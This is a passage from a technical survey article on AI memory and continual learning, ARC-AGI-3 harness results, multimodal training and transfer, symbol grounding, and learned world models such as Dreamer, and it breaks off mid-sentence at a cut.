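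The later layers in these runs still had full attention and could look back at any earlier token. In a stricter test, Pan and Behrouz restricted those layers too, so that only the memory could carry information from one segment to the next. Adding the memory raised accuracy from 26.8% to 35.2% on QuALITY and from 15.8% to 32.3% on LongHealth. With or without the memory, the model could not reliably retrieve specific items across segments. This test is the more informative of the two, and it suggests that the updated weights hold something like the gist of a text but few of its details.

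Titan-Llama does improve efficiency. With five converted layers, it processes long prompts more than 20% faster than the original and uses 24% less memory while generating text.

Chen built a model, Mela, around such memories from the start. It has two memory modules, one of which updates more often and keeps more detail. This design is based on how the brain is thought to turn experiences into general knowledge. Chen trained Mela at three sizes on 5 billion tokens, with inputs of up to 4,096 tokens, and used perplexity to compare it with modern transformers of equal size. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, so lower is better. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens.

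| Parameters | Transformer, 4K tokens | Mela, 4K tokens | Transformer, 32K tokens | Mela, 32K tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 million | 12.56 | 12.01 | 303.56 | 14.50 |
| 800 million | 11.35 | 10.04 | 497.85 | 13.41 |
| 1.2 billion | 9.53 | 9.20 | 597.37 | 11.85 |

Mela performs slightly better than the transformers at the length used in training, and at eight times that length only the transformers' performance collapses. But the transformers were not trained on long inputs and used none of the standard techniques for handling them. Mela's main network processes text only in segments of 2,048 tokens, plus whatever the memory supplies, so it never has to handle an unfamiliar length. Chen did not test a plain transformer limited to the latest 2,048 tokens, which would probably also have avoided the collapse. The results show that Mela tolerates long inputs, but not that it makes much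 use of text from 30,000 tokens earlier.

An ablation on the smallest model supports this. When Chen removed the neural memory, perplexity rose from 16.30 to 16.73, so the memory helps, but modestly. Removing a gate on the attention inside the memory modules raised perplexity nearly three times as much. Chen measured only perplexity, so Mela's effect on answering questions or solving problems is unknown. Both papers test models of up to about a billion parameters, and neither tests whether anything in the memory is still usable in a new session.

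### Catastrophic forgetting

The one-number memory also shows why lasting storage in weights is hard. After two updates, M was 1.5, approaching its target of 2. If the next pair has a key of −1 and a value of 1, the target for M becomes −1. Each update moves M halfway there, first to 0.25 and then to −0.375. Given the old key of 1, the memory now returns −0.375. The system was never told that the earlier association was wrong, but learning the new one changed the weight that both depend on.

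Each of the billions of weights in a large network contributes to many of its abilities. Training only on new material changes those weights to suit that material, and performance on older tasks can fall steeply, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. One remedy is to mix old examples into the new training, which requires keeping the old data and processing it again. Another is to freeze the existing weights and put new learning into separate ones, as Pan and Behrouz did. This protects what the model already knew, but later memories can still overwrite earlier ones in the new weights. Retrieval and notes avoid the problem by leaving the weights unchanged, which largely explains their popularity.

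Networks that train for a very long time on changing tasks can also lose the ability to learn anything new, a separate problem called loss of plasticity. Richard Sutton and colleagues developed an algorithm called continual backpropagation to address this. Ordinary training gives a network's units random weights only once, at the start. Continual backpropagation tracks how much each unit contributes to the network's output and periodically gives a small fraction of the least useful units new random weights, so that some units are always available to learn new things.

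Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, makes a larger claim for the idea. In *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a podcast episode from the venture-capital firm Sequoia Capital, he calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind the algorithm. He has a stake in being right, since he and Javed have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn continually, and a podcast is not a place to present experiments. His argument also has a gap, because resetting little-used units makes room for new learning but may erase something the network will need later. To preserve old knowledge, the network needs a way to distinguish those units from ones it can safely reset.

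Their case for continual learning itself is stronger. They argue that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator, so whatever an agent has learned is an approximation that will go out of date. No amount of training before release can remove the need to update it. But this doesn't establish where the updates should be stored. For example, a company can put its new refund policy in a text file, and a model that reads the file will be up to date on the policy.

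### Facts and skills

The refund policy is a fact, and facts suit external stores because a system can write one in a single step and a tester can check it with a single question. A skill is harder to write down because it has to change what the system does in new situations. Human memory keeps facts and skills partly separate. Henry Molaison, a patient who could not form new conscious memories after brain surgery in 1953, improved from day to day at tracing a star while watching his hand in a mirror, but he did not remember practising.

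Language models with external stores are in almost the opposite position, since they can keep a record of every practice session without getting any better at the task. Storing procedures as text can narrow the gap. Feng and colleagues tested ElasticMem on ALFWorld, a simulated household in which an agent has to complete chores, and stored plans instead of conversations. The success rate was 66.3% higher than the best competing method's with the smaller model and 27.2% higher with the larger one, again in relative terms. A written plan helps the system choose and order steps that the model can already carry out, but it can't give the model the ability to carry out a new one.

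The update rule in Titans doesn't close the gap between storing facts and learning skills either, at least as Pan and Behrouz use it. It trains the memory to reproduce a value from a key, which is the form a fact takes. Learning a skill requires feedback on whether an action worked, and text contains little of that.

### ARC-AGI-3 and the two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize released in March 2026, tests whether a system can learn something new as it plays. Its 135 turn-based games have no instructions or stated goal, so a player has to try things, notice what changes, work out what counts as winning and apply what it has learned to later, harder levels. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that people solved all the games without prior knowledge, while every leading model at the time scored below 1%.

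The score compares the number of actions a system takes with the number taken by the second-best of ten people playing for the first time. For each level it is

$$\left(\frac{\text{human actions}}{\text{AI actions}}\right)^2$$

with a maximum of 1. A system that needs 100 actions where the person needed 10 gets 1%. Memory therefore matters a great deal. An agent that loses track of what a button does has to press it again, and the formula punishes each repetition.

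Developers can easily build a harness that helps a model with one game. The Decoder describes a test with Duke University in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, using a hand-crafted harness, scored 97.1% on a known game and 0% on an unfamiliar one. The skill on the known game came from the people who wrote the harness. ARC Prize therefore kept custom harnesses off its official leaderboard.

General-purpose memory is harder to rule out. In July 2026 OpenAI complained that the official ARC-AGI-3 harness put its models at a disadvantage. According to The Decoder, the harness discarded the model's reasoning after each action, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% under those conditions. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports a company run that kept the reasoning and used compaction. In that run, GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels of a game in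 which no leading model on the official leaderboard had passed the first.

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, ARC Prize ran it in two setups. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the Standard harness carries forward notes that the model has chosen to keep, while the Provider Adapter preserves the model's reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* also reports the levels of reasoning effort, which control how much the model reasons before it acts.

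| Model | Harness | Reasoning effort | Score | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Standard | maximum | 62.7% | about $26,000 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter | high | 99.9% | about $19,000 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter | none | 96.7% | not given |

The weights were the same in every run, so a better network cannot explain the 37-point gap. The adapter runs also used less reasoning effort, which should if anything have lowered their scores, yet Astra scored 34 points higher with the adapter and no reasoning effort than with the Standard harness and maximum effort. The Next Web reports that, on games solved with both harnesses, the adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens and were about 3.7 times as fast. How a system retains its recent history can evidently matter more than how long it reasons about its next move.

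The adapter adds preserved reasoning and compaction together, so the comparison does not isolate the cause. ARC Prize would have to test each alone to separate their effects. The run without reasoning effort presumably left little reasoning to preserve, so it hints at the cause but does not establish it. Astra may also have been at a disadvantage in the Standard harness if OpenAI had trained it to work with the adapter's features. The percentages do not show how badly the Standard runs went. Because the formula squares the ratio, a system that completed every level with 26% more actions than the human baseline would score about 63%, the same as one that played most levels perfectly and failed the rest.

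Both harnesses gave Astra a memory, so the gap measures the difference between two kinds of memory, not the value of having one. Neither run involved learning in Sutton's sense, because the weights never changed and the notes were used for only one game. The runs therefore don't show whether playing one game would improve Astra's play in later ones.

Astra's 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which much of the press coverage compared, come from different harnesses, as The Next Web pointed out after making the same comparison itself. In the Standard harness, Astra scored 55 points higher than Sol, a larger difference than the one between Astra's scores in the two harnesses. Part of that gain is visible in Astra's notes, where it recorded the rules of each game in its own compact shorthand, so the better network also made better use of the same simple memory. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and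 persistent critic of language models, was impressed by this but called its robustness the key open question in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

### What an agent has to remember

In *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026) use a theorem to explain why games like these cannot be played well without memory. They consider an agent that must do well under several hidden conditions, which they call domains. Their test case is ForkWorld, a corridor that ends in a fork. The agent knows whether its target lies up or down, but the "up" action moves it up in the normal domain and down in the swapped domain. The two domains look identical, yet at the fork the right action in one is wrong in the other.

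The theorem depends on these assumptions:

- The domain stays fixed for a whole episode, and the agent observes everything else that affects what happens next.
- The agent's choice depends only on its goal and its memory, where memory means anything it computes from its history.
- In both domains, every policy close to the best possible reaches the same state with probability at least ρ, at a time no later than T.
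- At that state the good actions in one domain are all different from the good actions in the other, and each good action is worth at least g more than any other.

Let γ be the discount factor, a number below 1 by which the value of a reward shrinks with each step of delay. Let ε be the most that the agent falls short, in any domain and for any goal, of the best policy for that domain. If ε is below ½ργᵀg, the agent's memory at the shared state cannot have the same distribution in the two domains. Yamin and colleagues also prove how different the distributions must be:

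$$\mathrm{TV} \;\geq\; 1 - \frac{\varepsilon}{\rho\,\gamma^{t_1} g} - \frac{\varepsilon}{\rho\,\gamma^{t_2} g}$$

TV is the total variation distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. The agent reaches the state at time t₁ in one domain and t₂ in the other. If an agent always reaches the fork at step 10, with γ at 0.99, g at 0.5 and a shortfall of 0.05, each fraction is about 0.11, so the distance must be at least 0.78.

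The proof is by contradiction. An agent that rarely chose a good action at the shared state would lose too much value, so in each domain it must choose one most of the time. Its choices depend only on its goal and memory, and the goal is the same in both domains. If its memory were also the same, it would choose the same actions in both, but no action is good in both. Its memory must therefore differ between the domains.

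Yamin and colleagues trained several small agents in ForkWorld. One without memory succeeded in 19% of trials, well below the 50% expected from picking an arm at random, because contradictory feedback left it wavering at the fork. An agent that saw its last three steps reached 88%, and two with recurrent networks, which carry a running internal state, reached 75% and 78%. An agent that received the domain as part of its input scored 100%, but a recurrent agent with the same information scored only 78%, so the recurrent agents' shortfall probably comes more from the difficulty of training them than from a lack of memory.

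The researchers then tried to identify the domain from each agent's internal state. When an agent first reached the fork, their accuracy was about chance, at 48%. After an agent had tried one arm and come back, accuracy rose to between 97% and 100% for the agents with memory and stayed at 50% for the one without.

The experiment does not meet the theorem's condition when the agents first reach the fork. The theorem compares an agent with the best policy for each domain, which takes the correct arm at once. No agent in ForkWorld can match that policy in both domains, because nothing in the corridor indicates which domain applies. The experiment therefore illustrates the theorem's reasoning more than it tests the theorem. For the theorem to apply strictly, an agent must be able to find out the domain before it chooses an arm.

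The theorem also doesn't specify what form the memory takes. A context window, a note file and a set of updated weights would all satisfy it. In ForkWorld, a plain record of three steps did better than a learned internal state. The theorem does rule out an agent that performs nearly perfectly everywhere using only its current observation. But an agent only has to remember differences that change the best action, so two domains that call for the same behaviour can look identical in memory.

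In a second theorem, Yamin and colleagues add a family of artificial goals, each of which rewards some feature of the next state. If the agent's memory contains enough to estimate the value of every action for every one of these goals, some decoder can approximately recover from that memory how each action changes the environment. In the experiment, a decoder trained on one recurrent agent's state predicted the move at the fork wrongly 17% of the time, against 46% for always guessing the most common outcome. The theorem's assumption is strong, because being able to value every action for every such goal is already close to knowing what each action will do. An agent with only a few ordinary goals may never need to remember that much.

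## Adding images, sound and other inputs

A better memory can keep only what reaches the model, and pictures and sounds can reach a language model only as vectors.

### From pixels and sound waves to tokens

Software first cuts an image into square patches. An image of 224 by 224 pixels, cut into patches of 16 by 16, has 224 ÷ 16 = 14 patches along each side and 14 × 14 = 196 in total. Each patch consists of 256 pixels with a red, a green and a blue value, which makes 768 numbers. In the simplest design, the network multiplies this list p by a matrix W, whose values it learns in training, and adds a vector s for the patch's position:

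$$e_i = W p_i + s_i$$

The embedding e has the same length as a word's embedding, so the rest of the network can treat the picture as 196 more tokens, about as many as 150 English words would take.

Smaller patches preserve finer detail but require more computation. Patches of 14 by 14 pixels turn the same image into 256 tokens, while patches of 32 by 32 produce only 49. With 16-by-16 patches, doubling the image's width and height to 448 pixels raises the count from 196 to 784. Because attention compares every token with every other, the number of comparisons within the image grows sixteenfold. Developers therefore often shrink images first, which can make small print illegible.

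The patch embeddings sit among the text tokens in a single sequence, as *More Than Seeing* (2026) describes, and training scores the model only on its text predictions. Suppose a photograph comes before the caption "a dog asleep on a sofa". The model can guess "on" from grammar, but it predicts "dog" and "sofa" better if it attends to the patches. This kind of training rewards making sense of the picture only when that improves the text predictions.

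Sound takes one more step, in which software slices a recording into short overlapping windows and measures the energy at different pitches in each. The result is a spectrogram, a kind of picture of the sound over time. OpenAI's speech recogniser Whisper takes a window every 10 milliseconds and merges neighbouring ones, so a second of speech becomes 50 vectors. A transcript of the same second would need only three or four tokens, but it would lose the tone of voice, the hesitations and every noise that isn't speech.

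Some inputs need no encoder. In *Beyond Language Modeling*, Tong, Fan and colleagues (2026) wrote a robot's movements as strings of numbers, which their model processed as ordinary text.

### Attached encoders and training from the start

The way to build a multimodal model with the least compute is to attach a trained image encoder to a trained language model. In native training, developers instead train one model on both text and images from the start, hoping it will integrate them more thoroughly.

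Shukor, Fini and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models*, trained 457 models from scratch. Some passed images through a separate encoder and others fed the patches straight into the main network. The measure was loss, the logarithm of perplexity, which fell with training computation C at almost the same rate in both designs:

$$L_{\text{encoder}} \propto C^{-0.0494}, \qquad L_{\text{no encoder}} \propto C^{-0.0492}$$

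With or without an encoder, ten times the computation reduces the loss by about 11%. After further training on questions about images, models with 1.5 billion parameters averaged 47.6% without an encoder and 46.8% with one. But both designs learned everything from scratch, so the comparison doesn't show how much a pretrained encoder would have helped.

Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026) tested that in *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* by training two families of models at 11 sizes, one with a ready-made encoder called SigLIP 2 and one without any encoder. On text, the two families were practically equal. On data with images, the models without an encoder needed more computation at every size to reach the same loss, about 1.6 times as much at the largest budget in the main comparison. They also went through an early stage of slow progress, which a trained encoder avoids, before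 improving sharply. Chen and colleagues suggest that these models initially processed text without using the image patches, because the patch representations carried no useful information yet, and that those representations could not improve while they went unused.

The gap narrowed as the models grew. If the trend continues, it will close at around 6 × 10²¹ arithmetic operations of training, far fewer than the roughly 10²⁵ used to train a recent flagship model. The projected point varies by subject, coming early for science questions with simple diagrams and much later for captions and text inside images, where seeing well matters most.

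Training a ready-made encoder also takes computation. *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (2026) counts that computation within a fixed budget of about 10²² operations. An encoder trained together with the language model did as well as encoders whose separate training used up to 15% of the budget, and better than those whose separate training used 60%. In *NaViL* (2025), enlarging the encoder brought diminishing gains, while enlarging the language model kept reducing the loss. A ready-made encoder therefore looks like a way to save computation, and there is little sign that either design produces a different kind of competence.

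Attaching other inputs to a trained language model has another advantage, because most developers already own such a model. Shukor and colleagues compared native training with starting from a model trained on more than 2 trillion tokens of text. The native model caught up on image captions within 100 billion tokens, but it may need up to a trillion to catch up on text and on documents that mix text with pictures.

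### Transfer between data types

New inputs let a model do new tasks. A text-only model cannot find the fracture in an X-ray, however well it reasons. Sight and hearing accounted for a third of GPT-5's lead over GPT-4 in Hendrycks and colleagues' battery of tests. A much bolder claim is that learning from images also improves reasoning on tasks without images.

The best-known early claim of transfer came from Google's PaLM-E, a 2023 language model that also took in camera images and robot sensor readings. Its developers reported that it did better at individual robot tasks when trained on web data and several kinds of robot task together than when trained on one task alone. Because those tasks involved images, the result doesn't show that training on images helps with text tasks.

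One way to test whether training on images helps with text-only problems is to compare a language model with a multimodal model built on it. *Can LLMs See Without Pixels?* (2026) tests spatial reasoning through written descriptions. The multimodal Qwen2.5-VL-72B scored 45.5% and its text-only counterpart 42.6%. In a smaller pair, the multimodal model scored 42.1% and the text-only model 37.9%. *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* (2026) also finds that multimodal models generally do better on questions about turning to face another way. *Grid Spatial Understanding* (2026) finds no clear pattern on grids described in text. On its navigation tasks, the multimodal model did better in the Mistral family, worse in the Qwen family, and about the same in the Llama family. None of these comparisons isolates the effect of images, because the developers also gave the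 multimodal versions extra training.

Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch*, controlled the text more strictly. They trained models from scratch on 250 billion tokens of text and added zero to 75 billion multimodal tokens. These are the final scores, in per cent, for their largest model, which uses 3 billion parameters at a time. BIG-Bench Hard contains difficult reasoning problems, and this version of SpatialEval describes mazes and maps in words.

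| Multimodal tokens added | Average of 16 text benchmarks | BIG-Bench Hard | SpatialEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.8 | 45.0 | 36.0 |
| 25 billion | 45.5 | 43.6 | 39.3 |
| 50 billion | 45.2 | 45.4 | 38.0 |
| 75 billion | 46.0 | 40.8 | 41.4 |

The average rises by 1.3 points, but the model with the most images also trained on 30% more tokens. The text-only model gained about 2 points over its last 75 billion tokens, so another 75 billion tokens of text might have raised the average just as much. The gain on SpatialEval is harder to explain by extra training, because the text-only model's score there did not improve over those last 75 billion tokens. SpatialEval scores are noisy, however, and the text-only model's fell from 40.3% to 36.0% between its last two checkpoints. Averaged over each model's last four checkpoints, the score is 4 points higher with the most images (42.1%) than without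 images (38.1%).

At a fixed training budget, adding images makes a model somewhat worse at predicting text. Wu and colleagues estimate that a model trained with the largest share of multimodal data needs about 17% more computation than a text-only model to predict text equally well.

Tong and colleagues found a similar balance in larger runs, which combined 520 billion tokens of text with as many of other data. Models trained with added video predicted ordinary web text as well as those trained on text alone, or slightly better. Adding captioned images made predictions slightly worse, probably because captions are unlike other writing. On a less familiar collection of texts, every mixture did a little worse than text alone.

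Transfer in the opposite direction was much stronger. Tong and colleagues trained one model on 100 billion tokens of questions about images, and others on 20 billion tokens of such questions plus 80 billion tokens of other data. Every model trained on a mixture outperformed the first, even when the other data was plain text. *Magistral* (2025), a report on the French company Mistral's reasoning models, describes a similarly surprising result. Reinforcement learning on text-only problems raised a model's score by 5%, to 70%, on MMMU, a set of university-level questions with images. On a version that puts the question inside the image, the score rose by 12%, to 52.1%.

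### How images can change reasoning about text

Visual training could lead to a small gain on spatial problems if it leaves something in the network that the model later reuses for text. *Seeing to Generalize* (2026) shows one way this could happen. A model had to look up a property of one item in a list of shapes, and training never used more than eight shapes. The text-only model relied on position. Roughly, if the square came second, it looked for the second colour. With more than eight shapes, its accuracy fell to 37.2%. A model trained first on pictures, then on a mixture of pictures and text, learned to link each shape directly to its properties. It kept this more robust method when it went back to text. The task is artificial, but the experiment identifies a change in method as well as in score.

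Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, looked for such traces in ten existing multimodal models. For each model they averaged the internal vectors for text and those for images, and took the direction v from one average to the other. While the model worked on a text-only problem, they removed the part of its internal state h that lay along v:

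$$h \leftarrow h - (h^{\mathsf T} v)\, v$$

If h is (3, 4) and v is (1, 0), the result is (0, 4). Chameleon-7B is a model that handles images and text as one stream of tokens. Applying this operation to it cut accuracy by 27.6 percentage points on a task of judging whether a list of steps leads back to the starting point, and raised accuracy on true-or-false logic expressions by 5.6 points. None of 101 random directions had a comparable effect.

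The ablation shows that Chameleon uses this direction when it reasons about space, but a model that never learned to rely on it might reason just as well. Removing the same direction from LLaMA-7B, a text-only model, lowered performance by only 2 points, so visual training seems to have created the dependence in Chameleon. But in the Qwen family, the text-only models already had a direction whose removal hurt spatial tasks more than logic, by roughly 18 to 34 points, and visual training strengthened this effect.

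### Failures in visual and spatial reasoning

A model can fail a visual puzzle because it misreads the picture or because it reasons badly. Giving it the same puzzle in text helps separate these causes. *Is Visual Prompting All You Need?* (2026) does this with SPaRC, a set of puzzles that require drawing a path through a grid while obeying several rules. People solve 98% of them. With the grid in text, the best of seven openly available models, Qwen 3.5 397B, solved 38.0%, and four of the seven solved fewer than 10%. Images with added text symbols raised the best model's score to 48.4%. Since the models fail most puzzles even without an image, much of their difficulty is with reasoning.

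Models can also have trouble reading the picture. *Lost in the Grid* (2026) tests whether Qwen3-VL-8B, another open model, can locate objects on a game board. At first it was right 11.2% of the time from images and 24.6% from text. Training on 20,000 questions with images raised its accuracy on images to 100%, so the design can support the skill, but its accuracy on the same boards in text rose only to 25.8%. Training on text instead brought it to 100% on text and 20.8% on images. A narrow skill like this one evidently doesn't transfer from pictures to words automatically, even within one network.

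The order of training also matters. *What MLLMs Learn about When they Learn about Multimodal Reasoning* (2025) presents the same problems as diagrams and as text. When models had first been trained thoroughly on written reasoning, reinforcement learning with images mainly improved their perception. Without that earlier training, it improved perception and reasoning only modestly.

These failures come from open models, and the strongest closed models may not share them. GPT-6 Astra, with its better harness, completed nearly all of ARC-AGI-3's games, which also take place on grids. So a score of 38% on SPaRC may not be a limit of the method.

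### Whether text alone can supply meaning

Philosophers and linguists have a more basic reason to expect a text-only model to lack something. In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked how anyone could learn Chinese as a first language from a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary. Every definition leads only to more symbols, never to the things they stand for. Harnad called this the symbol grounding problem and proposed that some symbols must connect to the world through the senses. The rest can then get their meaning by combination, as "zebra" does for someone who knows horses and stripes.

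Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied the argument to language models in 2020. They imagine two people on separate islands who exchange messages through an undersea cable. An octopus taps the cable, learns the patterns and begins to answer in place of one of them. It can manage small talk. Then a bear attacks the other islander, who asks how to make a weapon out of sticks. The octopus cannot help because it has never seen a stick or a bear. Bender and Koller argue that meaning is a relation between words and something outside language, so a system that sees only words has no evidence of what the words relate to.

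One reply is that text carries traces of the information other inputs would supply. Minyoung Huh and colleagues argued in 2024 that networks trained on different kinds of data converge on similar representations, because the same world produced all the data. To test this, they checked whether captions that a language model represents as similar belong to pictures that an image model represents as similar. The overlap was larger for better language models but still small, about 0.16 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. This result supports the idea of a shared structure, but it doesn't show that a model can recover what a camera records from text alone.

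A second reply comes from people blind from birth, who learn about colour almost entirely through language. Judy Kim, Marina Bedny and colleagues reported in 2021 that blind adults agreed less with sighted adults about the colours of particular things but reasoned about colour in much the same way. They expected two fruits of one kind to match and two manufactured objects of one kind to differ, and they could explain why. So language can convey a good theory of colour to people who have never seen it. The comparison is limited because a text-only model has no senses, whereas blind people have touched the fruit. Harnad's own solution allows their ungrounded colour words to build on words grounded in their other senses.

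Experiments can test whether a model performs well, but not whether it understands "red". If missing senses held back a model's general reasoning, adding images should noticeably improve that reasoning. Tong and colleagues found that adding images left a model's language ability almost unchanged, even though they call text "a lossy compression of reality" and compare language models to the prisoners in Plato's cave, who see only shadows. The grounding argument may be right about meaning, but it has been a poor guide to which text tasks a model can do.

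### Interaction

In *AGI Is Not Multimodal*, a June 2025 essay in The Gradient, Brown University doctoral student Benjamin Spiegel argues that neither text nor added senses will be enough for general intelligence. He accepts that a model can learn not to write "The fridge is in the apple", but thinks it may do so by memorising which nouns fit which sentences, rather than by knowing that fridges are bigger than apples. He objects that the separate modules in multimodal models cut connections between the senses and language, that training on finished human concepts does not teach a model to form new ones, and that many problems, such as untying a knot, cannot be solved by manipulating symbols. He recommends building systems around acting in an environment, with one system for perceiving both text and images and another for all actions.

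The evidence counts most against the complaint about separate modules. That complaint implies that models that process image patches and words in one network should clearly outperform those with an attached encoder, but the scaling studies found that the two designs performed similarly. Spiegel's point about new concepts was fair in 2025 but is weaker now, because GPT-6 Astra wrote down rules it had not been given for ARC-AGI-3's games.

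It worked out those rules by acting, which supports the rest of Spiegel's argument. Acting on the world gives different information from receiving data. Someone who watches a video of a hallway may notice that the light comes on whenever a person enters. The cause could be a motion sensor or a switch by the door. If everyone enters in the same way, more video won't settle it, but a visitor can find out by walking in without touching the switch. Adding a camera to a model gives it more data but doesn't let it run this kind of test.

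In 1963, Richard Held and Alan Hein tried to separate the effects of seeing from those of acting. They harnessed pairs of kittens to a carousel so that one kitten's walking carried the other around in a basket. Both saw much the same things. The walking kittens learned to put out a paw when they approached a surface and to avoid a steep drop, but the carried ones did not. The carried kittens recovered after about two days of moving freely, so a little activity was enough for them to use what they had seen.

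Tong and colleagues' navigation experiment supports the same conclusion for neural networks. Their model predicted what a robot's camera would show after a given movement, and software used the predictions to plan a route. The training data included recordings of robots' movements and the results. With 200 billion training tokens in total, raising the share of this robot data above 1% didn't noticeably improve performance. In a separate comparison, adding 50 billion tokens of ordinary video to 50 billion of robot data worked better than doubling the robot data. The model could evidently learn most of what it needed by watching, although even the robot data were recordings, and the model never chose a movement and saw what followed. Moving a camera is also an easy case because many videos are shot with moving cameras, whereas handling a knot depends on force and touch, which video doesn't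 record.

Spiegel treats embodiment and interaction as one proposal, but software can have either without the other. A program that captions video from a robot's camera receives rich sensory input but has no influence on what the camera records. A text-only coding agent has no sensory input in the usual sense, yet it changes a program, runs it, reads the error message and tries again. It learns from the consequences of its actions, at least while they stay in its context window. For intellectual work, interaction may therefore matter more than added inputs, and it does not require a body.

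For physical work, the disagreement is partly about definitions. Spiegel says any AGI must be able to repair a car and prepare food, while Hendrycks and colleagues leave movement out of their tests. On Spiegel's definition, cameras and microphones are necessary but far from sufficient, because an AGI also needs experience of physical action. He points out that nobody has a stock of such data comparable to the text and images on the web.

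## Learned world models

The visitor who walks down the hallway without touching the switch finds out what one action does. A system that gathered enough knowledge of this kind could work out the result of an action before taking it, and a learned world model is meant to provide that ability. It estimates the next state of an environment from the present state and an action:

$$\hat{p}(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$$

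Here s is the state, a is the action, and p̂ gives a probability for every state that could follow. In chess, the state includes the position of the pieces, and each legal move leads to one new position. When a driver brakes on an icy road, the car may stop, slide or spin, so a good model assigns some probability to each outcome. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) contrasts a world model with a policy, which returns an action instead of a prediction.

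A video generator trained on dashboard recordings learns that cars usually slow down before red lights, and it can continue a recording plausibly. But it has no input for the driver's action, so it cannot show what would happen if the driver accelerated instead. Adding that input does not always solve the problem. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) describes a player building a wall in Oasis, a learned simulation of the video game Minecraft that accepts mouse and keyboard actions. After the player had placed a few blocks, Oasis filled in large structures that the player had never built. Buildings often follow a few blocks in recordings of the game, so this was a likely continuation, but the player's actions would not have produced those structures.

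A world model needs both a representation of the present state and a rule for moving from one state to the next. A photograph of a chessboard shows where every piece stands, but someone who doesn't know the rules of chess cannot use it to work out the next position.

*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) traces the idea to the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that organisms carry small working models of the world in their heads and test actions on them before acting. Richard Sutton turned this into an algorithm, Dyna, in 1990. After each real step, a Dyna agent updates its estimate of which actions lead to reward and records the result. It then replays several recorded steps and learns from them as if they had just happened. In a small maze in Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook, an agent without replay needed about 25 attempts to find a near-optimal path, while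 one that replayed 50 steps after each real step needed about three.

### Training a policy on predicted sequences

A program can list the few dozen squares of Dyna's maze in a table, but there are too many possible camera images to list. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber were the first to make the approach work at scale on images, in 2018. In their system, one network compressed each image into a short vector, or latent state, a second predicted the next vector, and a third learned to act by practising on those predictions instead of the real game.

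The Dreamer systems, which Danijar Hafner and colleagues have developed since 2020, refine this design. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the procedure, which has four steps:

1. The world model learns from recorded experience to predict the next latent state and the reward.
2. Starting from a recorded moment, the policy chooses an action, the world model predicts the result, and the policy chooses again. Researchers call the outcome an imagined sequence.
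3. A value network V estimates how much reward will follow each state, including reward beyond the end of the sequence.
4. Training makes the policy more likely to choose actions that led to high predicted reward.

The target for a state in an imagined sequence mixes the rewards predicted along that sequence with the value network's estimates:

$$R_t = r_t + \gamma\big((1-\lambda)\,V(z_{t+1}) + \lambda\, R_{t+1}\big)$$

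The predicted reward is r, z is the latent state, γ is the discount factor, and λ sets how much weight the target gives to the rest of the imagined sequence relative to the value network's estimate. Suppose γ is 0.9, λ is 0.5, and an imagined sequence of three actions earns a reward of 1 for the last action and nothing before it. The target for the last action is 1. If the value network estimates 0.4 for the state just before that action, the target for the second action is 0.9 × (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.63. If it estimates 0.2 for the state before that, the target for the first action is 0.9 × (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.63), or about 0.37. If the value network's estimate for the starting state was only 0.1, the first action's target is higher than the estimate, so training makes that action more likely.

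The third version of Dreamer made the design well known. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) reports that it was the first algorithm to collect diamonds in Minecraft from scratch, without recordings of human players. In an ablation, the researchers stopped either the reward signal or the signal from reconstructing observations from shaping Dreamer's internal representations, and found that Dreamer depended mostly on reconstruction. So most of what it learned about the game was not specific to any one reward.

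### Dreamer 4

The third Dreamer practised in the real game. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap set Dreamer 4 the harder problem of learning to reach a diamond from recordings alone. Experienced players need about 20 minutes, or about 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions, to find one. The recordings contain 2,541 hours of play by paid contractors and include every action they took.

The world model learns by restoring damaged frames. Software mixes the latent state z of a frame with random noise ε, and a network f must recover the original from the damaged version, the earlier frames and the player's actions:

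$$\tilde{z} = (1-\tau)\,\varepsilon + \tau z, \qquad L = w(\tau)\,\lVert f(\tilde{z}, \tau, a) - z \rVert^2, \qquad w(\tau) = 0.9\,\tau + 0.1$$

At τ = 0 the network receives pure noise, and at τ = 1 it receives the clean frame. The weight w reduces the importance of very noisy frames, because the network can learn little from them beyond what an average frame looks like. Another loss term trains the network to do in one large step what would otherwise take two smaller ones. The model can then produce a frame in 4 steps instead of 64, which is fast enough to run at the game's speed on a single graphics processor.

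The researchers next trained a policy to imitate the contractors, and then improved it on imagined sequences. They divided the imagined states into D⁺, where the return was at least as high as the value network expected, and D⁻, where it was lower. The policy minimises

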